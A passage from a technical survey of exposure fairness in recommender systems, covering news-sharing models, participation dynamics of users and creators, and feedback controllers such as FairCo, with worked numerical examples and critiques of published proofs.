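Under the population condition, this reduces to q_A / (1 − q_A) < 1, so q_A must be below one half. One of the paper's illustrations fails for the same reason. It has a much larger group B and passing probabilities close to one half in both groups, but the population condition allows such probabilities only when the groups are nearly equal in size.

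The effect itself can still happen. In round 2, article *b* overtakes *a* in group A whenever

ψ_A(*b*) × ψ_B(*b*) × (1 − q_A) > ψ_A(*a*)² × q_A

Suppose the groups are equal in size and have passing probabilities of 0.6. Group A has a ψ of 0.3 for *a* and 0.25 for *b*, while group B has a ψ of 0.1 for *a* and 0.9 for *b*. In round 2, 5.4 per cent of group A likes *a* and 9 per cent likes *b*. By round 3, these shares have fallen to 1.1 and 6.2 per cent. This fits another of the paper's illustrations, in which group B has an extreme preference for its own article and group A's preference is moderate.

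### Simulations with Facebook and Twitter data

Schoeffer and colleagues estimated the model's parameters from two public sources to see which of these cases might arise in practice. They used maximum likelihood, which picks the values that make the observed data most probable. They modeled how users' chances of liking an article vary with a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1.

The main source is *Exposure to ideologically diverse news and opinion on Facebook* (Bakshy, Messing and Adamic, 2015). From July 2014 to January 2015, the study followed 10.1 million US users who stated their political leaning. These users saw links to serious news 903 million times and clicked on them 59 million times. Among the serious news that friends shared, 24 per cent of what liberals could have seen came from the other side, compared with 35 per cent for conservatives.

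With the Facebook parameters, the best start almost always showed article *a* to group A, and the platform met the bounds by changing what group B saw. A tighter upper bound generally meant that more of group B saw *a*, the article it tends to like less. This suggests the second ratio was binding, because showing *a* to group B raises the group's likes for *a* and reduces the copies of *b* it passes to group A. Some settings with both bounds close to 1 had no solution.

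The price of fairness, which Schoeffer and colleagues measure in clicks, was close to 1 in most trials. It was lower than for a platform that chose its first readers at random or in proportion to group size. But the gap in exposure between the two articles was about the same with and without the bounds. A constraint that barely changes exposure will lose few clicks, as in the first row of the table above, so a price near 1 is weak evidence that a platform could correct a large inequality without losing many clicks.

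A different kind of platform provides better evidence that equalising exposure reduces success only slightly. *Signed Exposure* (Leshchikova, Kuskova and colleagues, 2026) uses a survey of 2,499 dating-app users to model a service that decides who receives messages from other people's AI agents. When the service could contact 10 per cent of users and chose them only by willingness, the less receptive group got 54 per cent as many contacts per member as the other group. Equalising the rates reduced successful contacts by 2.3 per cent, or by 0.2 per cent when the service could contact half of all users. The loss is small because it depends on the last people chosen from each group, who are about equally willing even though the groups' averages differ. But at the 10 per cent level, equal contact gave the less receptive group 1.7 times as much unwanted contact per member. A target that counts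 only likes does not measure this harm, because it leaves out people who see an article and dislike it.

The second source is three Twitter datasets from Garimella and colleagues, who filtered a 1 per cent sample of all tweets by keyword and used retweets to identify the two sides of each dispute. The networks range from about 23,000 users for Brexit to 374,000 for fracking. Garimella and colleagues estimated each user's chance of retweeting a post mainly from how often that user had retweeted each side before, and partly from how often the user had retweeted the friend who shared it. Schoeffer and colleagues used parameters from these data and again compared the constrained platform with a random one.

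Fitting the parameters to data makes the strength of the groups' preferences more realistic, but it doesn't test whether articles spread as the model assumes. The Facebook data record what people clicked under the feed they had at the time, so they can't show how tastes or sharing would change under a different feed. Bakshy and colleagues also caution that all their users had chosen to report a political leaning, and that people can read an article's summary without clicking.

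The number of rounds also matters. Users in the Facebook study clicked on about 7 per cent of the serious news in their feeds. If ψ were that low and each reader passed an article to one other person, at least 93 per cent of all likes would come in round 1. Requiring equal exposure on average over many rounds would then mainly constrain the initial allocation.

### Whether balanced viewpoints are fair

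Schoeffer and colleagues doubt that balance is always the right aim. They cite a 2018 study by Bail and colleagues, which suggests that seeing opposing views can make people more polarised, and a 2019 study by Becker and colleagues, which found that echo chambers do not necessarily increase polarisation. They would not apply the bounds to disinformation or hate speech. They also question whether a platform should control, and perhaps randomise, the political content a person sees.

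They compare their bounds to the Fairness Doctrine, a former rule of the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC). According to the Museum of Broadcast Communications' *Fairness Doctrine*, a 1949 FCC statement required broadcasters to cover controversial issues of public importance and to provide a reasonable opportunity for contrasting views. The Congressional Research Service's *Fairness Doctrine* distinguishes this from the "equal time" rule, which applies only to candidates for public office. The doctrine required each station to carry contrasting views, though not in equal amounts, so a regular listener could hear both sides. In the model, however, each user sees at most one article, and the bounds can hold even if hardly anyone sees an article from the other side.

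Schoeffer and colleagues note that the doctrine helped activists fight racist broadcasting but also helped the campaign against the Equal Rights Amendment. Politicians could also use broadcasting rules against their opponents. FIRE, a free-speech organisation, describes a campaign of challenges intended to "harass right-wing broadcasters" until the cost became too high for them, and says that Richard Nixon threatened stations owned by *The Washington Post*.

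The FCC repealed the doctrine in 1987. The Pew Research Center gives two of the FCC's reasons: cable television had made channels less scarce, and stations might be avoiding important issues because they did not want to present both sides. An opinion piece for CNN (2021) argues that a rule designed for scarce channels does not suit online media, where channels are abundant and misinformation spreads. Readers' attention is still scarce, however, so this objection is weaker for a rule about what a platform puts in front of people than for one about what it carries. The FCC's worry about avoidance applies more directly. A platform that finds the bounds too burdensome can drop both articles, which keeps exposure equal because neither group sees them.

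## Mathematical models in which users and creators stay or leave

The news model by Schoeffer and colleagues keeps both groups at a fixed size. When exposure affects who stays, the group sizes change too, which researchers call participation dynamics. A platform that controls its rankings can impose equal exposure today, but the two groups may still leave at different rates, and the platform has less reason to serve a group well once it has shrunk. So it matters whether equality between the groups is a steady state, and whether the system returns to it after a disturbance.

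### How a nearly equal audience becomes unequal

De Pasquale and colleagues use a version of the simulation by Pagan and colleagues. Users who get no recommendation are replaced by newcomers, who join each group in proportion to its current share. Group 1 starts with 495 members and group 2 with 505. Group 2 is slightly more interested in the content, so its members have a 50 per cent chance of a recommendation, compared with 40 per cent in group 1. Group 1 gradually shrinks to a small minority.

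The expected change per round is easy to work out if the platform makes a fresh decision about every user. Let *x* be group 1's share. Group 1 keeps 40 per cent of its members and fills a fraction *x* of all the empty places, so

next *x* = 0.4*x* + *x* × (0.6*x* + 0.5(1 − *x*)) = *x* − 0.1*x*(1 − *x*)

The 0.1 is the difference between the two chances of a recommendation. Group 1 falls to about 470 members after one round, 263 after ten and 112 after twenty. The initial difference of ten users has little effect, because group 1 would lose 25 members in the first round even if the groups started equal. In every steady state, one group has disappeared, and only the state without group 1 is stable.

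If the platform notices the problem after ten rounds and gives everybody the same 45 per cent chance, group 1's expected share stays at 26 per cent, because each group then loses and gains members in proportion to its size. The same holds for any other starting split. Random variation still moves the actual split a little each round and nothing pulls it back, so one group eventually disappears even under equal treatment. To restore the original balance, the platform would have to favour group 1 for a while.

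The collapse depends on two assumptions. The first is that the mix of newcomers matches the mix of current users. If half of all newcomers came from group 1 whatever its size, its share would settle at about 45 per cent and return there after a disturbance. The second is that whether a user receives a recommendation is drawn at random each round. If it depended on a lasting trait instead, so that the same users received one every round, people would stop leaving once everyone on the platform had the trait, and group 1's share would end up at about 43 per cent.

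### Creators who need a minimum of exposure

The earlier example with three creators, also from De Pasquale and colleagues, has two groups of 100 readers and one of 10. The mainstream creator has a relevance of 0.9 to both large groups. The niche creator, whom the small group prefers, has a relevance of 0.4 to one large group and 0.1 to the other. The third creator appeals to almost nobody. If *E* is a creator's share of all exposure, the chance that the creator stays is

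1 / (1 + e^(−100(*E* − 0.10)))

A creator with 10 per cent of the exposure has a 50 per cent chance of staying. That chance is below 1 per cent for a creator with a 5 per cent share and above 99 per cent for one with a 15 per cent share.

De Pasquale and colleagues compare an exposure floor, which guarantees every creator the same minimum share of views, with an opportunity floor, which guarantees each creator a minimum number of views in proportion to their total relevance to the audience. The table shows the consequences of setting each floor just high enough to give the niche creator 12 per cent of the exposure, with full equality for comparison.

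| Rule | Readers sent to mainstream / niche / third creator | Chance that niche creator stays | Chance that third creator stays | Average relevance now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best match for every reader | 200 / 10 / 0 | under 1% | almost 0 | 0.90 |
| Exposure floor | 160 / 25 / 25 | 88% | 88% | 0.76 |
| Opportunity floor | 184 / 25 / under 1 | 88% | almost 0 | 0.86 |
| Equal exposure | 70 / 70 / 70 | almost 100% | almost 100% | 0.46 |

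The platform can keep the niche creator from leaving with much less than equal exposure, which would roughly halve relevance. The opportunity floor reduces relevance less than the exposure floor does because it sends hardly anyone to the third creator. De Pasquale and colleagues add that the exposure floor could still be worth the lost relevance if the third creator were the only source of some viewpoint.

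They also argue that fairness over time can improve a platform's overall performance, but in this example the small group gains and the total barely changes. If the niche creator leaves, the relevance summed over all 210 readers falls from 189 to 182 per round. With the opportunity floor it is 181, and the platform has to accept that lower total for as long as it wants the creator to stay. The floor keeps ten readers at a relevance of 0.9 instead of letting them drop to 0.2, while about 15 readers in a large group get 0.4 instead of 0.9. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much one cares about the worst-served readers.

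### When viewers and providers attract each other

Kiyohara, Yao and Dean (2025), in *Policy Design for Two-sided Platforms with Participation Dynamics*, let both sides grow and shrink. Their viewers fall into groups, as do their providers. Write *V*ₖ for the number of viewers in group *k* and *P*ₗ for the number of providers in group *l*. The platform chooses πₖₗ, the chance that a viewer in group *k* sees something from provider group *l*. Then

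satisfaction of viewer group *k*: *s*ₖ = Σₗ πₖₗ × (*b*ₖₗ + *f*ₖₗ(*P*ₗ))

exposure of provider group *l*: *e*ₗ = Σₖ πₖₗ × *V*ₖ

Here *b*ₖₗ is how well the content suits the viewers, and *f*ₖₗ is the extra quality that comes with a larger pool of providers, which Kiyohara and colleagues call the population effect. For example, the best sports videos are better on a platform with many sports creators.

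Each group has a reference size, the number of members it would eventually settle at if its satisfaction or exposure stayed the same. Reference sizes, written *R*, rise with satisfaction for viewers and with exposure for providers. In every round, each group moves part of the way towards its reference size:

next *V*ₖ = (1 − ηₖ) × *V*ₖ + ηₖ × *R*ₖ(*s*ₖ)

next *P*ₗ = (1 − ηₗ) × *P*ₗ + ηₗ × *R*ₗ(*e*ₗ)

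The number η, between 0 and 1, sets how fast a group's size moves toward its reference size. A group with 100 members, a reference size of 60 and an η of 0.1 shrinks to 96 in one step.

In these equations, equal exposure in every round gives two provider groups identical reference sizes if they respond to exposure in the same way and at the same speed. The difference between their actual sizes then shrinks by a fraction η each round, so the gap closes even while the number of viewers rises or falls. Exposure itself becomes constant only when the number of viewers settles. If the groups respond differently, equal exposure leads to different sizes and so to different exposure per provider.

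#### Several steady states

Kiyohara and colleagues prove that a steady state always exists, and state that the populations converge to a steady state if η is small enough. Their example with one viewer group and one provider group has three steady states. As percentages of each group's maximum size, these are about 3 per cent of viewers with 6 per cent of providers, 50 per cent of each, and 97 per cent of viewers with 94 per cent of providers. A platform with the same rules and the same kinds of users can therefore end up nearly empty or nearly full, depending on its initial populations.

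Their printed condition for stability wrongly classes the middle state in this example as stable. At that state, an extra percentage point of providers raises the viewers' reference size by 2 points, and an extra point of viewers raises the providers' reference size by 1.5 points. A small disturbance therefore triples after one trip round the loop, so the state is unstable at any speed. The error is in the proof, which splits a matrix into blocks and treats the eigenvalues of two smaller matrices as those of the whole. The correct criterion is that a disturbance must shrink after one trip round the loop, and in this model the speeds do not affect whether it does.

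Kiyohara and colleagues use the faulty condition to argue that concentrated exposure can polarise a platform, but their explanation makes sense without it. If growth has diminishing returns, small groups respond most strongly to extra exposure, so a small provider group that still gets a fair share of views grows quickly. If the platform stops showing the group altogether, nobody sees any improvement in its work, and it cannot recover. Meanwhile, the popular groups have grown so large that extra views hardly increase them further, so the division into winners and losers lasts.

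Concentrating views on fewer provider groups can also reduce the number of both providers and viewers on the platform. If a provider group's reference size were ten times the square root of its views, one group with 100 views would support 100 providers, while two groups with 50 views each would support about 141 in total. Having fewer providers lowers quality for some viewers, who then leave. The resulting loss of views reduces the number of providers again.

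#### When looking only at today is good enough

A short-sighted policy shows each viewer group the providers who would satisfy it most right now. Kiyohara and colleagues conclude that this policy is optimal if all responses are linear and every provider group improves with size in the same way. Their proof compares it only with policies that mix in some random recommendations, and other policies can do better. Suppose two viewer groups each slightly prefer a different provider group, with base utilities of 1 and 0.99, and each viewer a provider group gains improves its content enough to raise the reference size of every viewer group that sees it by 0.2. The short-sighted policy then leads to 2.5 units of viewers in total, and sending everybody to the same provider group leads to 3.3, because under linear growth the total is higher with more concentration than the short-sighted policy produces.

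Kiyohara and colleagues also construct a case in which the short-sighted policy fails. Provider group A gives viewers a utility of 1 whatever its size. Group B starts at 0.9 but improves as it grows. If *a* is the share of recommendations that go to A, the eventual number of viewers, relative to showing only A, is

(0.9 + 0.1*a*) / (1 − 0.4(1 − *a*)²)

An equal split gives 6 per cent more viewers than showing only A, but showing only B gives 50 per cent more, so the best policy in this case gives A no exposure. If B gets less than a quarter of the recommendations, the platform has fewer viewers than under the short-sighted policy. The example supports planning ahead, but not necessarily sharing exposure equally. The argument for sharing depends on diminishing returns.

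#### The look-ahead policy and its tests

The policy that Kiyohara and colleagues propose calculates the reference sizes that would follow from each possible division of exposure, then picks the division that gives the highest total viewer satisfaction at those sizes. A weight β mixes this look-ahead policy with the short-sighted one. A platform that doesn't know how its users respond can first make partly random recommendations, fit curves to the results and plan with those curves.

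A simulation with 20 viewer groups and 20 provider groups compared a look-ahead policy, a short-sighted policy and random recommendations over 200 rounds. The short-sighted policy lost providers and did worse than random recommendations. Random recommendations kept the most providers, but the look-ahead policy produced more total satisfaction because it gave providers exposure to viewers who liked their work.

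A second test took viewers' tastes from KuaiRec, a dataset with 4.7 million interactions between 1,411 viewers and 3,326 videos. The short-sighted policy beat random recommendations and was about as good as the look-ahead policy in the end. A mixture with β at 0.6 did best. Kiyohara and colleagues trace the difference between the tests to how soon quality stops improving. In the first test, quality levelled off at around 100 providers per group, so spreading exposure brought many groups up to that level. The KuaiRec data don't show why anyone joined or left, so the second test still relies on invented rules for how people join and leave.

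Both tests evaluate policies by total satisfaction, which can hide losses for some viewers. *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (2026) presents an economic model that includes such losses. The algorithm in this model leaves some viewers worse off by showing them content that isn't worth their attention. It does this because the extra audience encourages creators to produce better work for viewers who value it more.

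### Earlier models of users who leave

Before the two-sided models, researchers studied how a machine-learning system loses the users it serves badly. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, consider a system, such as a speech recogniser, that its developers retrain each round on data from the remaining users. Its errors determine how many users stay:

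next *N*ₖ = *N*ₖ × *r*(*L*ₖ) + *b*ₖ

*N*ₖ is the size of group *k*, *L*ₖ its average error, *r* the fraction of users who stay at that level of error, and *b*ₖ a fixed number of newcomers. Developers usually train such a system to minimise the average error over all users, which gives a large group more influence than a small one.

One of their examples shows how this can undo equality. Half the users want the value 1 and half want −1, but the system must offer everyone the same value. A user's error is the squared distance between the value offered and the value they want, and a fraction e^(−error) of users stay. When the groups are equal, the system offers 0, everyone has an error of 1, and 37 per cent of each group stay. This steady state is unstable. If one group gains a few extra members, the offer moves towards the value that group wants, so a larger share of that group stays and a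 larger share of the other leaves. The difference in numbers grows by about 10 per cent per round at first, and the smaller group's share of users eventually approaches zero.

High turnover can keep a small lead from growing. If users were twice as sensitive to errors, so that a fraction e^(−2 × error) stayed, a small lead would shrink by about a third each round. When the groups are equal, only 14 per cent of users would stay on the platform each round, and equal numbers of newcomers to each group would soon dilute the lead. Hashimoto and colleagues find that the equal state becomes unstable when the system's response to group sizes is strong compared with the stabilising effect of arrivals and departures.

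The system could also aim to minimise the error of the worst-served group. In the example it would then always offer 0, both groups would stay at the same rate, and any lead would shrink by 63 per cent a round. Hashimoto and colleagues approximate this aim without knowing who belongs to which group. Their technique, distributionally robust optimisation, gives extra weight to users with large errors, on the assumption that a badly served group will be among them. They prove that every group then keeps at least a chosen minimum share if the worst error stays low enough and each group's share of newcomers exceeds that minimum. They concede that the condition on errors is hard to verify in practice.

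Hashimoto and colleagues tried the method on an autocomplete system for tweets in African-American English and Standard-American English. A thousand paid workers retyped tweets and said whether they would keep using the system. For the minority dialect, the share who said they would rose from 70 to 85 per cent, while satisfaction and retention fell slightly for the majority dialect. The experiment assigned workers to a dialect regardless of how they spoke, and it recorded stated intentions. The researchers then simulated the effect on group sizes over time.

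Zhang, Tekin and colleagues (2019), in *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making*, use the same equation for group sizes and ask what happens when the system must also satisfy a fairness rule in every round. They find that a gap between the groups keeps growing under a condition they call monotonicity. It requires that when a group's share rises, the system's decisions become better for that group and worse for the other. Common rules, such as accepting equal fractions of both groups, do not prevent this. The ratio of the groups' sizes tends towards

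*N*_A / *N*_B = (*b*_A / *b*_B) × (1 − *r*_B) / (1 − *r*_A)

where *r*_A and *r*_B are the fractions who stay in the long run. If both groups have 100 newcomers a round, and 90 per cent of group A stay but only 80 per cent of group B, A ends up with 1,000 members and B with 500. The gap has a limit in this case because new members of B keep arriving.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that a fairness rule preserves the groups' relative sizes if it equalises whatever makes people leave. If errors drive people away, the platform has to equalise errors. The conclusion also applies to exposure, because the equation for group sizes works with any cause of departure. If creators leave for lack of exposure, equal exposure keeps the sizes of two creator groups in proportion to the number of newcomers each group receives. It may not necessarily do so for two groups of readers who leave because the content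 bores them.

Other parts of these results are harder to apply to exposure. Both papers model the quality of a service, which can improve for everyone at once, as when a better speech recogniser reduces errors for all users. Views are more limited, so giving one group of providers more exposure usually leaves less for another. Equalising errors also has a drawback in the classification problem that Zhang and colleagues study, where the system can use a different cut-off for each group. If one group is easier to classify, the system can equalise errors only by making more errors on that group than necessary, which drives away some of its members without helping the other group.

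### A gap that equal treatment leaves in place

Groups can remain unequal in their behaviour even if nobody leaves. *Unintended Selection* (Raab and Liu, 2021) models isolated communities whose members imitate neighbours who do well when deciding whether to become qualified for a loan. The bank knows how credit scores relate to repayment and applies the same cut-off to everyone. The communities differ only in size and in how many people are qualified at the start.

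The system reaches a steady state when being qualified and being unqualified are equally attractive. This condition determines the average qualification rate but not the gap between communities. If the stable average is 50 per cent and two communities are the same size, rates of 40 and 60 per cent can last indefinitely, and so can 45 and 55. After a disturbance, the average returns to its stable value, but a small change in the gap persists without growing. The user example behaves similarly once the platform gives both groups the same chance of a recommendation.

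Raab and Liu remove the gap with feedback. At regular intervals the bank measures each community's qualification rate *q* and compares it with the average *q̄*. It then changes that community's cut-off by

−ε × (*q* − *q̄*) / (*q*(1 − *q*))

where ε sets the strength of the correction. This is a simplified but equivalent form of their formula. It raises the cut-off for the less qualified community, which may seem backwards. Near the stable state, however, a stricter cut-off makes qualification more worthwhile compared with applying unqualified. Raab and Liu point out that the bank could lower the cut-off for everyone at the same time, so that it rejects nobody whom it would otherwise have accepted.

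In Raab and Liu's simulation, the feedback rule closed the gap, as did separate profit-maximising cut-offs. A rule that required equal acceptance rates did not, and it led the bank to accept many unqualified applicants from the less qualified group. Raab and Liu consider their weakest assumption to be that the communities are completely isolated, and they suspect that even a little imitation across groups would close the gap without intervention.

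Algorithms that raise the ranking scores of under-exposed groups also work by measuring a gap and acting on it. Raab and Liu show that closing a gap in behaviour requires knowing which way people will respond. Extra exposure helps a group of creators catch up if it encourages them to improve, but could hold them back if it lets them attract the same audience with less effort.

### What an equal steady state needs

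Two groups can settle at the same size only if each gains as many members as it loses at that size. Equal treatment achieves this only if the groups also attract the same number of newcomers and respond to treatment in the same way. Suppose group A gets 100 newcomers a round and group B gets 50. If 80 per cent of A's members stay each round, A settles at 500 members, and B can match it only if 90 per cent of its members stay. The platform would have to serve B better for as long as the difference in newcomers lasts.

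An equal steady state is stable only if a group that shrinks tends to grow back. In the models by Hashimoto and colleagues and by Kiyohara and colleagues, a fixed inflow or a reference size can make this happen, as long as the platform doesn't shift its service too strongly towards the larger group. In the user example by De Pasquale and colleagues, a shrunken group also attracts fewer newcomers, so equal treatment doesn't bring it back. The platform then has to monitor the group sizes and keep correcting them.

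The models differ most in their assumptions about how people respond. Spreading exposure can enlarge the whole platform if returns diminish, but can shrink it if growth is linear. Zhang, Tu and colleagues (2020), in *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?*, find that the same fairness rule can narrow or widen a gap in qualifications, depending partly on whether acceptance gives people the resources to stay qualified or reduces their motivation. They also show that qualification rates can keep oscillating even when the system has only one steady state.

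None of these papers measured how many people left a platform after their exposure changed. The autocomplete workers' responses come closest, but they concern the quality of predictions.

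## Algorithms that correct exposure in every round

A platform that ranks content for every visitor can add up the exposure each group has had so far and favour the group that is behind. Engineers call such a rule a controller. A proportional controller corrects in proportion to the measured gap.

### A boost for the group that is behind

In its simplest form, the rule adds a boost to each item's relevance score and sorts the items by the result:

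score = relevance + λ × (how far the item's group is behind its target)

The number λ sets the strength of the correction. Suppose groups A and B have one article each, with relevance scores of 0.6 and 0.5, and the platform wants their total exposure to be equal. The article in first place gets 1 unit of exposure, the article in second place gets 0.63, and λ is 0.2.

| Round | A's lead in total exposure before the round | Score of A | Score of B with boost | First place | A's lead after the round |
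|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.50 | A | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.57 | A | 0.74 |
| 3 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.65 | B | 0.37 |

Round 4 starts from the same position as round 2, so from then on the articles take turns in first place. A's lead never exceeds 0.74 units, so after 100 rounds it averages less than 0.01 units per round. Exposure is therefore equal on average but not in any single round.

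The result depends on whether the platform measures the gap in shares of exposure or in running totals. *Producer-Fairness in Sequential Bundle Recommendation* (Rio, Soare and Amer-Yahia, 2025) uses a boost of λ times the difference between a group's target share of exposure and its share so far. With λ at 1, this rule would leave A with about 55 per cent of the exposure in the example, because it takes a gap of 10 percentage points to offset the difference in relevance. With λ at 0.2, B would never reach first place. A boost based on running totals avoids this because it grows for as long as A's lead grows. Rio and colleagues instead adjust λ over time, doubling it when exposure is too far from the target and halving it when exposure is comfortably close.

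### FairCo

The rule with running totals comes from Morik and colleagues, who call their algorithm FairCo. It aims to give each group exposure in proportion to its merit, which they define as the average relevance of the group's items to users. The gap between groups *i* and *j* is

*D*(*i*, *j*) = (average exposure of *i*) / (merit of *i*) − (average exposure of *j*) / (merit of *j*)

An item in group *j* gets a boost of λ × *t* × *D*(*i*, *j*), where *t* is the number of rounds so far and *i* is the group furthest ahead. Multiplying by *t* turns the average gap, *D*(*i*, *j*), back into a running total. If all merits are equal, the target is equal exposure, as in the table. On the news page where 51 per cent of readers want only right-leaning articles, FairCo would aim to give those articles 51 per cent of the exposure instead of 65.

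The platform has to estimate merit from clicks, which also depend on position. Suppose 40 per cent of readers would like each of two articles, but all 100 readers see one and only 50 see the other. The articles get 40 and 20 clicks. FairCo divides each click by the chance that the reader saw the article, which gives 40 for both. The correction works only if the platform knows those chances and none of them is zero.

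Morik and colleagues proved that the average gap shrinks at least in proportion to 1/*t*. Their proof assumes that the target merits are fixed and that relevance scores lie between 0 and 1. It also assumes that ranking one group entirely above another gives it at least as much exposure relative to its merit. If the running gap starts small enough, then

average gap after *t* rounds ≤ (1/λ + Δ) / *t*

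where Δ is the largest gap that a single ranking can create. Once a group's lead exceeds 1/λ, the other group's boost is at least 1 larger, which outweighs any difference in relevance. All of the other group's items then rank higher, so the lead can't grow. Below that level, one round can add at most Δ.

The running gap can still be large. In their experiments, Morik and colleagues set λ to 0.01, which allows a lead of about 100 units, an average of 0.03 per round after 3,000 rounds. With that λ, article A in the example would hold first place for the first 28 rounds and permanently keep a lead of about 10 units. A larger λ corrects the gap sooner but can make the ranking swing back and forth.

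#### Experiments with news and films

In each trial of the news experiment, Morik and colleagues picked 30 articles from a dataset that rates political bias and simulated 3,000 readers, each with their own political leaning. They used a version of FairCo that makes clicks rather than exposure proportional to merit. It reduced unfairness substantially and made the rankings only slightly less useful to readers. Relevance estimates based on raw clicks remained off by about 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the error of the corrected estimates approached zero.

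The researchers also tested whether a skewed order of readers would throw off the algorithm, sending up to 400 right-leaning readers first and then the same number of left-leaning ones. FairCo was the only method tested that kept unfairness low throughout this range. It also worked when one side had as few as one of the 30 articles.

A second experiment used ratings of 100 films from five studios and gave each simulated user a personal ranking. FairCo again reduced the gaps in exposure between studios while only slightly lowering ranking quality. But aiming for fair clicks could make exposure less fair, so a platform has to decide whether to equalise exposure or clicks.

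In both experiments, the rankings affected what users saw and what the algorithm learned, but they didn't change what users liked.

### The same rule as a price

A platform can reach the same rule by starting from what it wants to maximise. Brantley, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Ranking with Long-Term Constraints*, consider a platform that has an exposure target for a whole period, such as giving local artists half of a month's exposure. It maximises

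total engagement − φ × (shortfall from the target at the end of the period)

where φ is the cost of each missing unit. The difficulty is that the platform must rank items for each visitor before it knows who will come later. Brantley and colleagues derive a simple controller that meets the targets at a high cost in engagement, a more flexible one that they connect to FairCo, and one that plans for predictable changes in visitors' requests.

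A standard argument from constrained optimisation shows why FairCo fits this problem. Let μ be the price of one unit of exposure that counts towards the target. If engagement and exposure use the same position weights, the best ranking for a given μ sorts items by relevance plus μ times their contribution to the target. The correct price depends on future visitors, so the platform starts at zero and adjusts after each round:

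next μ = μ + η × (target for the round − exposure delivered)

The multiplier μ can't fall below zero, and as long as it stays above zero, it equals η times the total shortfall so far. The platform therefore sorts by relevance plus a constant times that shortfall, which is FairCo's rule. In the earlier example, the target would be for B's exposure to match A's, so the platform adds μ to B's score and subtracts it from A's. With η at 0.1, this produces the same three rankings as in the table.

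The two approaches also differ in how much engagement the platform should give up to meet the exposure target. Brantley and colleagues set a penalty of φ for each missing unit of exposure, so the platform should never give up more than φ in engagement to avoid one. FairCo's boost has no such limit, and the platform pursues the target whatever the loss in engagement. De Pasquale and colleagues also prefer weighing fairness against engagement to enforcing fairness as a strict rule.

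### Fair rounds that add up to an unfair total

Two groups can get equal exposure in every round even when exposure differs greatly among the items within each group. *Fairness of Exposure in Dynamic Recommendation* (Mansoury and Mobasher, 2023) gives an example with five rounds and lists of four items. An algorithm that gives each group two places in every list can keep choosing nearly the same items, so the others get little exposure. If the algorithm also accounts for past exposure, it can rotate the items without changing either group's share.

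They then simulated 600 rounds of film recommendations using MovieLens ratings. In each round, a model proposed 40 films per user, a correcting algorithm chose ten of them, and the users' simulated clicks became new training data. One version was designed to spread exposure equally among films in each round. The second also adjusted for each film's exposure in earlier rounds. The two differed only slightly within single rounds, but over the whole run the second version recommended more of the films and spread exposure more evenly. Both versions were slightly less accurate than the uncorrected model.

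The test provides little evidence about demand, because a film's chance of a click depended only on its position. Users clicked on the first film 61 per cent of the time and on the tenth less than 1 per cent of the time. It is also unclear how the memory worked. The printed formula divides a film's target for one round by its total exposure so far and rounds down, so a film with average exposure would have a target of zero after three rounds.

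### When relevance depends on past exposure

FairCo controls the exposure the platform delivers and takes how people respond as given. Brantley and colleagues allow visitors' requests to change over time, but in their model the platform's rankings don't cause the changes.

FairCo's guarantee about average exposure still holds if relevance scores change, because the proof allows them to vary in any way between 0 and 1 as long as the target merits stay fixed. Suppose that A's relevance in the first example rises to 1 and B's falls to 0. A's lead grows to about 5 units before B's boost offsets the difference in relevance, and then the articles take turns again. Average exposure still becomes equal, but the platform now gives B first place half the time even though nobody wants it, and clicks remain as unequal as users' tastes.

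FairCo's guarantee also covers only exposure per visit. If half the visitors leave, both groups lose half their views, so FairCo can't keep fair exposure constant by itself. Group sizes can change too, as in the models of users and creators who leave, and FairCo doesn't stabilise them.

The guarantee does not apply if the platform keeps updating merit and merit depends on exposure. Suppose people come to like whatever they see often, so that each group's merit becomes proportional to its exposure. If A gets 70 per cent of the exposure and B gets 30, their merits become 0.7 and 0.3. FairCo's gap is then zero, as it would be with a split of 90 to 10. A platform that wants equal exposure can avoid this by fixing equal targets in advance.

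The relevance estimates also lag behind changes in taste. Dividing clicks by the chance that an article was seen still gives the right average over past visitors, but if 20 per cent of the first 1,000 visitors like the article and 60 per cent of the next 1,000 do, the estimate is 40 per cent.

Brantley and colleagues rely on whoever sets the targets to account for how demand responds to exposure. They argue that it is easier for a platform to learn how small suppliers' total exposure affects the number of suppliers than to trace the effects of millions of separate rankings. This seems reasonable, but it means the controller can perfectly meet a badly chosen target.

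### Equal long-run averages for individuals

Even when two groups have equal average exposure, some of their members may do much better than others. Zhou, Ghosh and colleagues (2022), in *Closed-Loop View of the Regulation of AI*, propose a stricter standard called equal impact. Let *y*ᵢ(*k*) be what person *i* gets or does in round *k*. Equal impact requires that, as the number of rounds *K* grows,

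(*y*ᵢ(1) + *y*ᵢ(2) + … + *y*ᵢ(*K*)) / *K* → *r*

with the same *r* for every person and every starting condition. Equal treatment, by contrast, concerns a single round. For example, a lender might offer a $50,000 loan to everyone who has never defaulted. People with low incomes would default more often on such a loan and lose access to credit, so equal treatment would lead to unequal impact.

These long-run averages may not exist, or they may depend on where the system started. Equal impact therefore requires the system to be uniquely ergodic, which means that it settles into the same statistical pattern from every starting point. Its state can keep changing at random, but the long-run probability of each state is fixed. Unique ergodicity does not guarantee equal impact, however. If one creator posts on 80 per cent of days and another on 20 per cent, whatever the platform does, their averages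 are predictable but unequal.

*humancompatible.interconnect* (Nazarov, Quinn and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to test for this property by comparing two copies of a system that start in different states but experience the same chance events. If the distance between the copies shrinks on average by at least a fixed percentage each round, the starting state eventually stops mattering. The paper offers software that estimates the rate of shrinkage by simulation.

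Fioravanti, Mareček and colleagues (2018), in *On the Ergodic Control of Ensembles*, prove that a system is uniquely ergodic under certain conditions. The controller must be stable, so that the effect of its starting state fades. People's responses must vary smoothly with the controller's signal, and each possible response must always have some minimum probability. If people choose from a fixed list of responses, they must also be able to move between all of them without getting stuck in a regular cycle. Griggs, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Predictability and Fairness in the Interconnections of Ensembles*, extend these results to two-sided markets such as ride-hailing, where one controller sets passenger prices and another assigns rides to drivers.

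Zhou and colleagues illustrate equal impact with simulated mortgages for 1,000 households from 2002 to 2020. The default rates of three racial groups moved towards a similar level, but the simulation covers only 19 yearly steps, so it can't establish the long-run averages.

### Why accumulating past errors can make the start matter

Many controllers add up past errors, which engineers call integral action. Nazarov and colleagues give the usual formula:

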